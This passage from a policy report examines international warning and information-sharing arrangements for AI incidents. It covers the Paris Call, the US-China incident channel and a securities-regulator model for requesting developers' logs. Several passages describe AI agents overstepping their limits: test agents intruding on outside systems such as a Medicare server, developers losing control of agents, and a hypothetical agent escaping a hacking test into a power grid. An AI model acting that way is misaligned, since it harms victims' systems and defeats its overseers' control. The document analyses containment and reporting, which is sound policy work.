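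| Did the system do something unusual or unexpected? | Yes, agents taking a test had attacked an outside company |
| Could it cause harm in other countries? | Yes, the platform has users worldwide and the agents could reach systems abroad |
| Are other governments likely to restrict the model or the developer? | Possibly |

Two clear yes answers are enough to require a warning. Under the health regulations' timetable, the United States would have had to send one by 23 July at the latest, seven weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

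The answer would have been less clear on 16 July. An official who didn't know that AI agents were behind the intrusion might have seen an ordinary hack of an American company and answered yes only to the question about spread. The causation test of Gomez and colleagues would have had the same problem. Four days later, the case would probably have met their third criterion and been escalated without debate about severity, because the developer had lost control of its agents. Both rules therefore depend on how fast the developer identifies its own system.

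The two-of-four rule correctly calls for a warning here, but it would also call for one after much smaller incidents. With diseases, the second and third questions filter out many events because most diseases are familiar and many outbreaks stay local. AI agents are new enough that much of what they do wrong is unexpected, and almost anything on the internet can cross a border. An agent that posts unwanted advertisements on a few foreign forums could get two yeses. An AI version should probably require a yes on serious actual or potential harm and on one other question, and keep a short list of events, such as loss of control, that always require a warning.

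### Why governments delay

A government that reports an outbreak can lose trade and tourism within days. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of covid-19 on 24 November 2021. By 26 November, Britain and EU countries were restricting travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

The political scientist Catherine Worsnop argues in *Concealing Disease* (2019) that better surveillance is not enough to get states to report outbreaks quickly, because a government that expects trade and travel barriers has a reason to hide what it finds. In *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2017), she looks to countries' internal politics to explain why they impose such barriers. She argues in *Provoking Barriers*, on the West African Ebola epidemic, that the WHO's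 declaration of an emergency may have encouraged countries to impose restrictions.

The Ebola epidemic also shows how common travel restrictions are. Rhymer and Speare (2017) compared countries' travel rules during the epidemic with the WHO's advice, which opposed general bans on travel. Of the 187 countries for which they found information, 58 had exceeded or disregarded the advice, and 43 of those had barred foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries. This is good evidence that a government has reason to fear reporting an outbreak. It is harder to establish how many days of delay this fear causes, because a weak laboratory can also make a report late, and researchers can only study outbreaks that eventually came to light.

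In AI, a warning would cost the country's economy less, because foreign governments could suspend one model or one developer's contracts and leave the rest of its trade alone. But the loss would fall on a few companies that governments care about a great deal. Canada, for instance, announced a $1.6 billion investment in the AI developer Cohere shortly before it signed the Paris Call, according to Global News. A government with money in a developer has a reason to wait for more facts before warning others about that developer's model. The victim's government may hesitate too, since a warning reveals that its systems were easy to enter.

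One remedy is to limit what recipients may do with a warning. The health regulations require restrictions to be based on scientific evidence and to go no further than necessary. A country that significantly interferes with travel or trade must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. Judging by the Ebola figures, such rules restrain governments only weakly. For AI, members could promise to restrict only the system named in a warning and to lift the restriction once the developer has fixed the fault. A broader promise would be unwise, because a government must be able to switch off a dangerous agent on its own networks.

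Another remedy is to let victims, researchers and employees raise the alarm too, so that a government gains less by staying silent. A government that says nothing may then suffer the restrictions anyway and also lose its reputation for honesty. This was the point of letting the WHO use unofficial reports, and it is probably more likely to work than appeals to restraint. It is less effective for AI incidents that only the developer can see, where employees may be the only other source.

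### False alarms

Faster warnings will include more mistaken ones. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein and colleagues tested how well officials judge which events to report under the health regulations. They sent ten fictitious events to the contact points of 193 states, and 74% replied. An expert panel had judged that five of the events required notification. A median of 82% of the contact points agreed with the panel on those five, but only 51% agreed that the other five did not require notification. Officials who apply the four questions thus tend to report too much, which is the safer error as long as somebody sorts the reports afterwards.

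The WHO does that sorting for disease. If governments warned each other directly about AI, each recipient would have to do its own sorting, which would be hardest for small countries. The "alert" class of Gomez and colleagues would partly solve this, because a government could use it to send an uncertain report without asking anyone to act. Each message could also include a confidence level and a date by which the sender will confirm or withdraw it. The sender should face no penalty for withdrawing an alert. Otherwise officials will wait until they are sure, and the warning may come too late to be useful.

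### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the nearest thing to an international commitment on AI warnings. President Emmanuel Macron of France presented it after a meeting on 9 November 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that about 50 people took part in person or by video, including representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. The Call builds on earlier statements, including the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026).

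The official text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three parts. In the first, signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. In the second, on responsibility, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Policy makers recognise that the law must make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

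The third part covers "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". It calls rapid alert systems essential and says they should build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. But signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, losses of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The clearest promise in this part is that policy makers will offer secure, confidential whistleblowing channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation.

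The Call's reference to precursor signals goes further than most national laws because it covers near misses. Companies and governments can also share information among themselves or with each other. The Call does not specify which incidents require a warning, how soon the warning must be sent, through whom, or what it must contain. A government could therefore learn of another Hugging Face intrusion, tell nobody for a month and still comply.

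Government.nl lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The lists changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and includes a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. It also names four civil society signatories and says the statement remains open to new endorsements.

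*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and Australia is not on the list. The United States and China are setting up their own incident channel, but that does not help a third country. The US government has the most authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but it has promised the signatories nothing. The three companies did sign, however, and could warn the nine governments directly, which may be the Call's main practical use for now.

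Critics have concentrated on enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reports. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how signatories will enforce the commitments. This objection is strong for the promises on shutdown mechanisms and independent evaluation. For early warning, the missing details are a more immediate problem than the missing penalties, since the nuclear convention has no penalties either but still specifies whom each member should call and what to say. The nine governments could supply most of those details without a new treaty by exchanging contact points staffed at all hours and agreeing on a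 one-page message and a short list of events that always require one.

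## The United States and China incident channel

The United States and China have the most advanced AI developers, and neither signed the Paris Call. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI incident channel of their own. It would connect two governments that restrict each other's technology and accuse each other of hacking.

### From New York to Shenzhen

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of who had staffed it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to stabilise the relationship,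 while Washington treated them as a way to manage security risks. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI again (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The incident channel came out of trade negotiations. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American export controls on chips. Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and by 26 September both governments had announced an agreement.

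The American and Chinese announcements are nearly the same, but they use different terms for the incidents the channel covers. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", as reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but did not adopt it. The difference could matter later because a crash caused by a driverless car is an AI incident, but an American official could argue that it has nothing to do with super intelligence.

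Both texts also announce a wider dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China's Commerce Ministry said that He and Bessent would lead it as part of their trade consultations and had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting, Bessent said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment.

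Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said on American television the next day that they had agreed military AI decisions should involve humans, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is broader and commits neither country to anything specific.

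By then the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next dialogue, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is not yet clear whether that session took place or what it settled, so the September texts and Bessent's remarks remain the best guide to how the channel will work.

### What the two governments have not defined

Neither government has said publicly which officials will run the channel or what the two sides will do after one sends a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November. The September texts also don't define an incident or list what a message must contain. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to stop their warships from colliding, covers most of these points for naval incidents.

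| Question | US-China AI channel | Incidents at Sea Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Undefined | Collisions, damage and other incidents at sea between the two sides' ships and aircraft |
| Who sends and receives messages? | Not stated; Bessent and He lead the wider dialogue | Each navy, through the other country's naval attaché |
| What must a message contain? | Not stated | "Appropriate information" |
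| What happens afterwards? | Not stated | The two sides review the agreement's working every year |

The 1972 agreement is vague about what a message must contain, but naval officers on both sides already knew what to report about a collision. Officials have no similar shared practice for reporting incidents involving AI agents.

Staffing is probably the most urgent of the four questions. Neither Bessent's department nor He's office leads its country's response to cyberattacks, so a warning sent to either would have to be forwarded and might not reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile attack. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the operators.

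Defining an incident is harder. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes that the channel cover misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Attacks that are clearly hostile and attributed to a state would go through other channels. This division is sensible once the cause is established, but a government most needs to ask questions in the first hours of an intrusion, before anyone knows the cause. The channel should therefore accept questions about any unexplained intrusion until one side has formally blamed the other.

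### What a message can do without trust

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking ability, and the agent escapes the test and gets into a Chinese power company's control system. Investigators in China see a skilled intrusion from American servers into equipment that a hostile state would want to disable, and China may prepare to retaliate. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a warning that AI-enabled cyber incidents could "easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". Washington could tell Beijing that nobody ordered the intrusion and that the company is shutting the agent down.

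Even if the two countries disliked and distrusted each other, the United States would have a selfish reason to send that message and China would have one to read it. But a US government that had ordered the attack would want to send the same message.

A message claiming an accident is persuasive to the extent that an attacker would be less willing to send it than an innocent government. Suppose Beijing considers an accident and an attack equally likely, and expects Washington to claim an accident in 80% of real accidents. If Washington would also claim an accident in 80% of attacks, Beijing learns nothing from the claim, and the probability of an accident stays at 50%. Now suppose the message must list the addresses the agent used and every system it entered, so that Chinese engineers can lock it out. An attacker would seldom disclose this, perhaps in 10% of cases, so the probability of an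 accident after such a message rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to others.

Timing matters for the same reason. An attacker that warned its victim before the victim noticed anything would give up the secrecy of its operation, but it would lose almost nothing by issuing a denial after the victim complained.

Beijing could still have good reasons to doubt a detailed message. An attacker might reveal one operation to protect another, disclosing only some of the systems it had entered. The best evidence is the developer's own record of the agent's run, but a company or government could edit it, and handing over the whole record would reveal a great deal about the model to a rival. The useful facts are therefore those the victim can check in its own logs, such as times, addresses and files opened. These can show what the agent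 did, but they can't prove that nobody told it to do so.

Beijing may also not accept that an American developer is separate from the American government. OpenAI has worked for the US Defense Department since 2025, and its chief executive would look to many Chinese officials like a government contractor. Americans have similar doubts about China. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state for the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The Straits Times reports that Bessent spoke on 20 November of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. An official who believes this will find it hard to accept that the next Chinese intrusion was a malfunction.

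A message can be useful even if the recipient only half believes it. It may lead a government to spend another day checking its logs before retaliating, and by then the traffic may have stopped when the sender said it would.

### Warships and hotlines

This kind of message probably helped in one Cold War incident. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the coast of Egypt. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could check this by watching where the aircraft went.

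The Incidents at Sea Agreement also relied on actions that each side could see. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers had collided with the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement bars ships and aircraft from simulating attacks on the other side, for example by aiming guns at its ships. Ships must signal their intentions when they manoeuvre close together, so the other side would see within minutes if a captain signalled a turn and did not make it. Each side also normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea.

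The agreement didn't limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail, which made it easier to accept. It did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet vessels intentionally bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The comparison with AI is therefore encouraging about accidents, but much less so about disputes in which one side uses force to send a message. It is also weakened by the difficulty of attribution, because a naval officer can see whose ship is approaching, while the victim of an AI agent may not know who developed the agent or who gave it instructions.

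The record of hotlines between Washington and Beijing is worse. The two governments agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Clinton said it was a mistake, but President Jiang Zemin did not take his call for about a week, and China did not accept the American explanation of faulty maps. In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone senior. By February 2023, the two defence ministries also had a line, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that month, China's defence minister refused his American counterpart's call.

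These failures came mostly from how Beijing handles communication, not from equipment. Beijing sometimes refuses to talk as a way to show displeasure, and Chinese officials below the top leaders may not dare to answer before those leaders have decided what to say. A China-US Focus analysis called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because of this record.

That conclusion seems too strong, because some calls do get through. In October 2020 the top American military officer, General Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not about to attack, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared it would. An AI warning could also be sent in writing, as messages were on the original hotline to Moscow, which was a teleprinter. A written message can arrive while the recipient's leaders are still too angry to speak. If it contains the addresses needed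 to block an intrusion, the affected government has a practical reason to open it. Both sides could also approve a short reply in advance, so that a duty officer can acknowledge the warning without asking a minister.

Political quarrels are a more serious threat. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air, is their countries' closest equivalent to the 1972 agreement. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that these meetings stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. The balloon crisis happened during this 20-month suspension.

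Contact between the two countries is good at the moment. The officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and a separate military group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and Mint reports that the two governments have extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. Washington tightened its chip rules again on 16 November. If the trade talks collapse, the incident channel could close too, unless the two sides first move its daily operation to technical staff who keep working during a dispute.

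### How ambitious the channel should be

Supporters of the channel mostly propose modest arrangements. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the military maritime agreement as a model and argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The maritime talks stopped for 20 months but then resumed, which the Geneva talks on AI never did. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds that the channel should create no enforceable commitments and give neither side an advantage. It also recommends that officials use the channel routinely, outside emergencies, so that it still works when they need it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking. From the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), in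 *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the dialogue to deal with the risk that humans lose control of the most advanced models. Bessent has said later talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

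Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is more cautious. It rejects seeking an agreement that constrains Chinese and American AI development, an idea it attributes to the former US official Chris McGuire. It also considers the analyst Paul Triolo's proposal too ambitious for the next phase. Triolo wants a crisis mechanism in which the two governments define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, biosecurity and stolen models.

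Much of this disagreement is about red lines, which a warning channel doesn't need. Two governments can report an escaped AI agent to each other without agreeing on which cyber operations are forbidden, just as the American and Soviet navies reported collisions without agreeing on where their fleets could sail. The cautious view is probably right that the United States and China can't agree on red lines for now, but that is a weaker objection to a channel consisting of a mailbox, a list of contacts and a monthly test message.

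### Getting the facts from developers

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, so its government may learn that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese network only if the developer chooses to report it. If the Medicare server had been in Shanghai, no message would have gone through the channel while OpenAI kept the intrusion to itself, and a message in September would have looked more like an excuse than a warning.

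This supports the view that each government should require its own developers to report incidents to it before working out how to inform the other. The argument is convincing for unprompted warnings, but it doesn't account for questions from the affected country. If Chinese engineers find an intrusion, Beijing can give Washington the time and the addresses and ask whether an American AI agent was responsible. A developer can search its records for one address on one night much faster than it can search billions of runs for any kind of misbehaviour. American companies would probably answer voluntarily, since the alternative is to let China treat their mistake as an attack by the United States.

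Chinese authorities can demand records from Chinese developers more easily than US authorities can from American ones, but Chinese law restricts what they may then send abroad. Beijing would have to decide in advance which facts its duty officers may send without separate approval.

The United States and China can open the channel before finishing their domestic reporting rules, but each government needs someone at every large developer who will answer its questions at any hour and has the authority to stop an AI agent.

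## How a regulator asks a foreign regulator for information

When American or Chinese developers answer a foreign government's questions voluntarily, a message through the incident channel may be enough. If a developer refuses, the victim's government can't compel it to hand over records held abroad, and has to ask an authority there that can. Securities regulators have had this problem for decades, because someone who manipulates a share price in Toronto may trade through a broker in Singapore, and only the broker knows whose account it was. They deal with it through the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets. The memorandum is the most developed model for exchanging information on request.

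### The securities memorandum

Regulators sign the memorandum themselves, and it is not legally binding. But each declares that no domestic secrecy law or blocking statute should stop it from collecting the listed information and handing it over. A blocking statute is a law that forbids people to give information to foreign authorities without permission.

A regulator makes its request in writing, describing the facts, the purpose of the investigation, the information it wants and why that would help, the laws that someone may have broken, and anything it knows about who holds the records. A standard form also includes the period the documents should cover and when the regulator would like a reply. In an emergency, the regulator can telephone first and then confirm the request in a signed document.

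The receiving regulator must be able to provide what is in its own files and to demand records from anyone who may have them, including firms it does not supervise. To allow a trade to be reconstructed, those records must show who owned the account, who placed the order, when, at what price, and where the money went. The regulator must also be able to take statements from people involved.

A regulator that receives a request may not refuse it on the ground that the conduct would be legal in its own country. This rule would matter more for AI than it does for share trading, because countries disagree widely about what counts as an AI incident. California probably did not require a report of the Medicare intrusion, so without such a rule an American authority could have refused an Australian request about it for that reason alone.

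The memorandum allows four grounds for refusal:

1. Helping would break domestic law.
2. The receiving country has already begun a criminal case against the same people on the same facts, or has finally punished them, and the sender cannot show that its own sanctions would be different.
3. The request does not follow the memorandum.
4. Helping would harm the public interest or an "essential national interest".

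The fourth ground is undefined, so a government determined to protect a company can usually use it to refuse a request. The refusing regulator must still give its reasons and consult the requesting regulator. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016), a stronger version that members can also sign, requires those reasons in writing. It also drops the word "essential", which makes the ground slightly wider as written.

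The permitted-use rule lets the regulator that asked use the information for its stated purpose and related ones, including fines, civil proceedings and criminal prosecutions. It needs the sender's consent for any other purpose. This suits fraud cases but fits badly with penalty-free reporting of the kind India plans, because the foreign regulator could use a developer's own report to fine that developer.

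An AI memorandum could let an authority choose between two kinds of request. Under a safety request, the authority could use the logs it receives to find other victims and repair the damage, but not as evidence against the developer. An enforcement request would allow penalties but would probably take longer. Developers might reasonably object that investigators who have read a log may then obtain the same facts in some other way. The safety request would therefore need to ban investigators from using the log to build a case, not just from producing it in court, and such a ban is hard to police.

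Both sides must keep the request and the answer confidential. If a court or another body with legal power demands the information, the regulator that received it must warn the sender before complying and claim any available exemption. The Australian government gave the Senate its emails about the Medicare intrusion because a senator asked for them. If an American regulator had supplied OpenAI's logs, it would have wanted to know beforehand whether the Senate could get those too.

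The regulator that receives information may give it to a self-regulatory body, such as a stock exchange that polices its own members, if that body can keep it secret and will not use it for competitive advantage. The recipient would normally need the sender's consent to share it with a third country for a separate investigation. This is a minor obstacle in a securities case, because the third country can make its own request. After an AI incident, however, the third country may not know that there is anything to ask about. An agreement covering AI incidents should therefore let the recipient pass on technical traces, such as network addresses and file names, without asking the sender again.

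The 2002 memorandum sets no deadline for a reply. Under the enhanced version, the receiving regulator must acknowledge a request and name a contact person within seven working days, and must report on progress within seven working days of being asked. It only has to send the information "in a timely manner". That may be fast enough for a two-year fraud inquiry, but an authority with an AI agent still running on its networks would also need to use early notification.

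### Checking an applicant's powers

A regulator can sign the memorandum only after other members have checked that its laws let it do what the memorandum requires. The applicant answers nine questions and attaches the statutes that support each answer. The questions cover its powers to obtain records and statements and share them abroad, including in cases where it has no interest of its own. It must also explain how long firms have to keep records, which secrecy laws apply, and how it would protect foreign information.

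According to IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the secretariat then checks that the application is complete and sends it to one of seven verification teams, made up of enforcement specialists from member regulators. The team questions the applicant, often more than once, and shows it a draft report. A screening group reviews the report and makes a recommendation to three committee chairs, who decide. An applicant that disagrees can take the matter to IOSCO's board. The process usually takes several months.

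An applicant learns exactly which required powers it lacks. It can then join a list of members that have promised to seek new legislation, and show its parliament which changes the law needs. A regulator that has wanted stronger powers for years may find this process more useful than the memorandum itself.

The teams verify that the regulator's answers about its legal powers match the statutes, but they can't tell whether it will use those powers when a request embarrasses a large local company. A failure to use them becomes known only when another signatory complains. Insurance supervisors have a similar memorandum, and their association, the IAIS, assesses each applicant's confidentiality rules before the applicant can sign.

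Most eligible securities regulators have signed. IOSCO's annual report for 2024 lists 130 signatories out of 157 eligible members, and IOSCO (2026) gave the total as 131 in February. The newest is probably Belize, which signed in December 2025, according to Greater Belize Media. Mondo Visione (2026) still described it as the latest signatory at IOSCO's annual meeting. Pressure is part of the reason so many have signed. Markets Media's *iosco tightens cross border cooperation* reported that IOSCO suspended the voting rights of members that did not sign.

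Signatories exchanged information 526 times in 2006 and 6,359 times in 2024. The total since the memorandum began is about 63,000. These figures are good evidence that regulators find the system worth using, but much weaker evidence that it gets information out of reluctant countries, because they leave out how many requests failed and how long answers took.

Far fewer regulators have signed the enhanced version. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* counts 30 in May 2025, including the commission. All must be able to obtain auditors' working papers and compel people to attend interviews. Those on the upper tier must also be able to obtain telephone and internet records, including a subscriber's name, payment details, network addresses and session times. Investigators would often need the same records to find out who was running an AI agent. SFC's *IOSCO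 EMMOU*, a list that Hong Kong's securities regulator updated in December 2025, shows the United States on the upper tier but Britain and Australia on the lower one, which means that even two close American allies with experienced regulators have not agreed to supply internet records in securities cases.

In a review of how countries regulate crypto-assets, IOSCO found that authorities still made "relatively limited" use of existing mechanisms for sharing information across borders, because many were still writing their rules. AI regulators are at an earlier stage, so they would probably make little use of a memorandum signed next year at first.

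### A request for a developer's logs

Suppose the United States and Australia have both signed an AI version of the memorandum. One night in March, an AI agent deletes appointment records from a Melbourne hospital's server. The hospital's logs show that the agent connected from American network addresses between 2.10 and 3.05 am. Australia's incident authority traces the addresses to a small Californian developer, which does not answer the authority's emails.

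The authority writes to its American counterpart with the times, the addresses and the names of the deleted files. It says it wants to know how the agent got in, whether it entered other hospitals and whether anyone broke Australian law. It asks for the record of the agent's run for the 48 hours around the event. The record should include the instructions the agent received, each command it sent, the results it got, the model version and the name of the customer or employee who set the task. The request can fail at nine points.

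| Step | How the request can fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the developer | The addresses belong to a cloud company that won't name its customer | Power to obtain subscriber records for a foreign authority |
| Finding a counterpart | No authority abroad handles AI incidents, or it receives reports but can't demand records | A list of authorities whose powers other members have checked |
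| Drafting the request | It asks for "all relevant logs" and the counterpart sends it back | A standard form with times, addresses and record types |
| Comparing the laws | The deletion is neither illegal nor reportable in the developer's country | A rule that this is no reason to refuse |
| Checking for other cases | American prosecutors have already charged the developer over the same facts | Early consultation between the two authorities |
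| Finding the logs | The developer never kept them or has deleted them | A legal duty to keep logs, and a quick order to preserve them |
| Getting them from the developer | It goes to court to protect trade secrets or its users' privacy | Extracts, or inspection at the counterpart's office |
| Sending them abroad | The government refuses in the national interest | A written explanation and an unclassified summary |
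| Using them in Australia | The authority may not give them to another affected country | Consent sought in the original request |

Today, a request is most likely to fail because the other jurisdiction has no suitable counterpart to receive it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but SB 53 does not give it the power to demand logs, and most countries have no incident authority. Few governments could pass an admission check like IOSCO's if one existed for AI.

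Missing logs are probably the next most likely problem. Securities law in most countries makes brokers keep records of every trade for years, and the memorandum relies on those records. The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but those rules don't apply yet, and a small developer elsewhere may delete its logs after a few weeks to save storage. Neither version of the memorandum lets a regulator ask for data to be preserved while it prepares a full request. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime does let a member have another member preserve computer data for at least 60 days, but it serves criminal investigations, and in the Medicare case the Australian police had not opened one.

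A poorly drafted request is the easiest failure to avoid. The hospital's authority wants 48 hours of one agent's activity and can supply the addresses the agent used. If the developer has indexed its logs, an engineer could probably find the record in an afternoon.

### Laws that open or close the way

Without an AI memorandum, the Australian authority would have to rely on whatever help its counterpart can give under existing law. The European Union and the United States each have about half of what a working information exchange requires.

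Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. The regulator must have a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. An Australian regulator would therefore need to negotiate one before an incident, since it could hardly do so in the days afterwards.

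The EU's AI Office can demand documents and inspect premises, so it is better equipped to obtain logs than almost any other AI regulator. But Article 78 covers exchanging information and does not let the office collect evidence for another country. If the office had already investigated the developer, it could share its file. It probably couldn't open an investigation just because Australia asked, whereas a securities regulator must help even when it has no interest of its own in the case.

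Logs may also contain personal data, such as a user's name or a patient's records, and EU law restricts sending such data abroad. Securities regulators faced the same restriction and in 2019 set up a separate arrangement for European authorities to transfer personal data to non-European ones. An AI memorandum would need something similar to include European members.

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, use its investigative powers for a foreign agency, even if the conduct breaks no American law. The foreign agency must be investigating fraud, deception or practices substantially similar to those that the FTC's own laws prohibit. It must also promise to keep the material confidential and use it only for law enforcement. The FTC considers whether the other country would help in return, whether helping would harm the American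 public interest and whether the practice injures a significant number of people.

An agent that deletes hospital records has not deceived a consumer, but the FTC could argue that failing to contain it was an unfair practice, as it has long done with careless data security. That argument is untested, and there is little time to test it because the Act expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, as it did in 2012 and 2020. Australia plans to introduce its bill for a new regulator in 2027, so the regulator might lose its best route to American evidence around the time it starts work.

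Trade secrets are an obstacle in almost every country. A US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. The EU Act lists source code among the things officials must protect. Developers have good reason to worry about sharing the full record of an agent's run, which can reveal its hidden instructions, its tools and some of the company's methods, because a foreign government may favour a competitor. But an investigator seldom needs the full record. Times, commands and files opened on the victim's server are mostly facts about the victim, so a developer has little reason to call them trade secrets.

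National security is harder to work around. If the developer was testing the agent for a defence ministry, the log may be classified, and the regulator may not be allowed to confirm that it exists. Governments that trust each other can share such material through their intelligence agencies. The victim learns what happened, but its regulator usually can't quote the material in a public decision or show it to a court. An unclassified summary of the addresses and systems involved would meet the most urgent needs.

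Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is the most important blocking statute for AI. It forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. A company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and lose its licence in serious cases. A Chinese developer that wanted to help an Australian investigation would therefore need permission to send its own logs.

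The same article says that Chinese authorities will handle foreign requests under treaties and agreements, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. So the route Beijing accepts, at least in principle, is a request from one authority to another. A memorandum could speed up such requests by settling in advance which records need no case-by-case approval, but Beijing would keep its discretion. China's securities regulator signed the IOSCO memorandum in 2007 and declared, like every signatory, that no blocking law should prevent it from providing information. American regulators still spent years trying to get auditors' papers on Chinese companies. In 2012 they brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the large accounting firms, which said that Chinese law forbade them to comply. American inspectors gained full access only in 2022. Mainland China does not appear on the Hong Kong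 regulator's list of signatories to the enhanced memorandum, which explicitly covers audit papers.

France, like China, has a blocking statute. Its 1968 law forbids people to hand over economic, commercial or technical documents for use in foreign proceedings, except through treaties and other agreed channels. It would apply to a French developer such as Mistral AI. Its supporters see it as a way to make foreign authorities use official routes instead of pressuring companies directly. That aim is reasonable as long as the official routes work. When they don't, the law protects companies with something to hide as much as those facing unreasonable demands.

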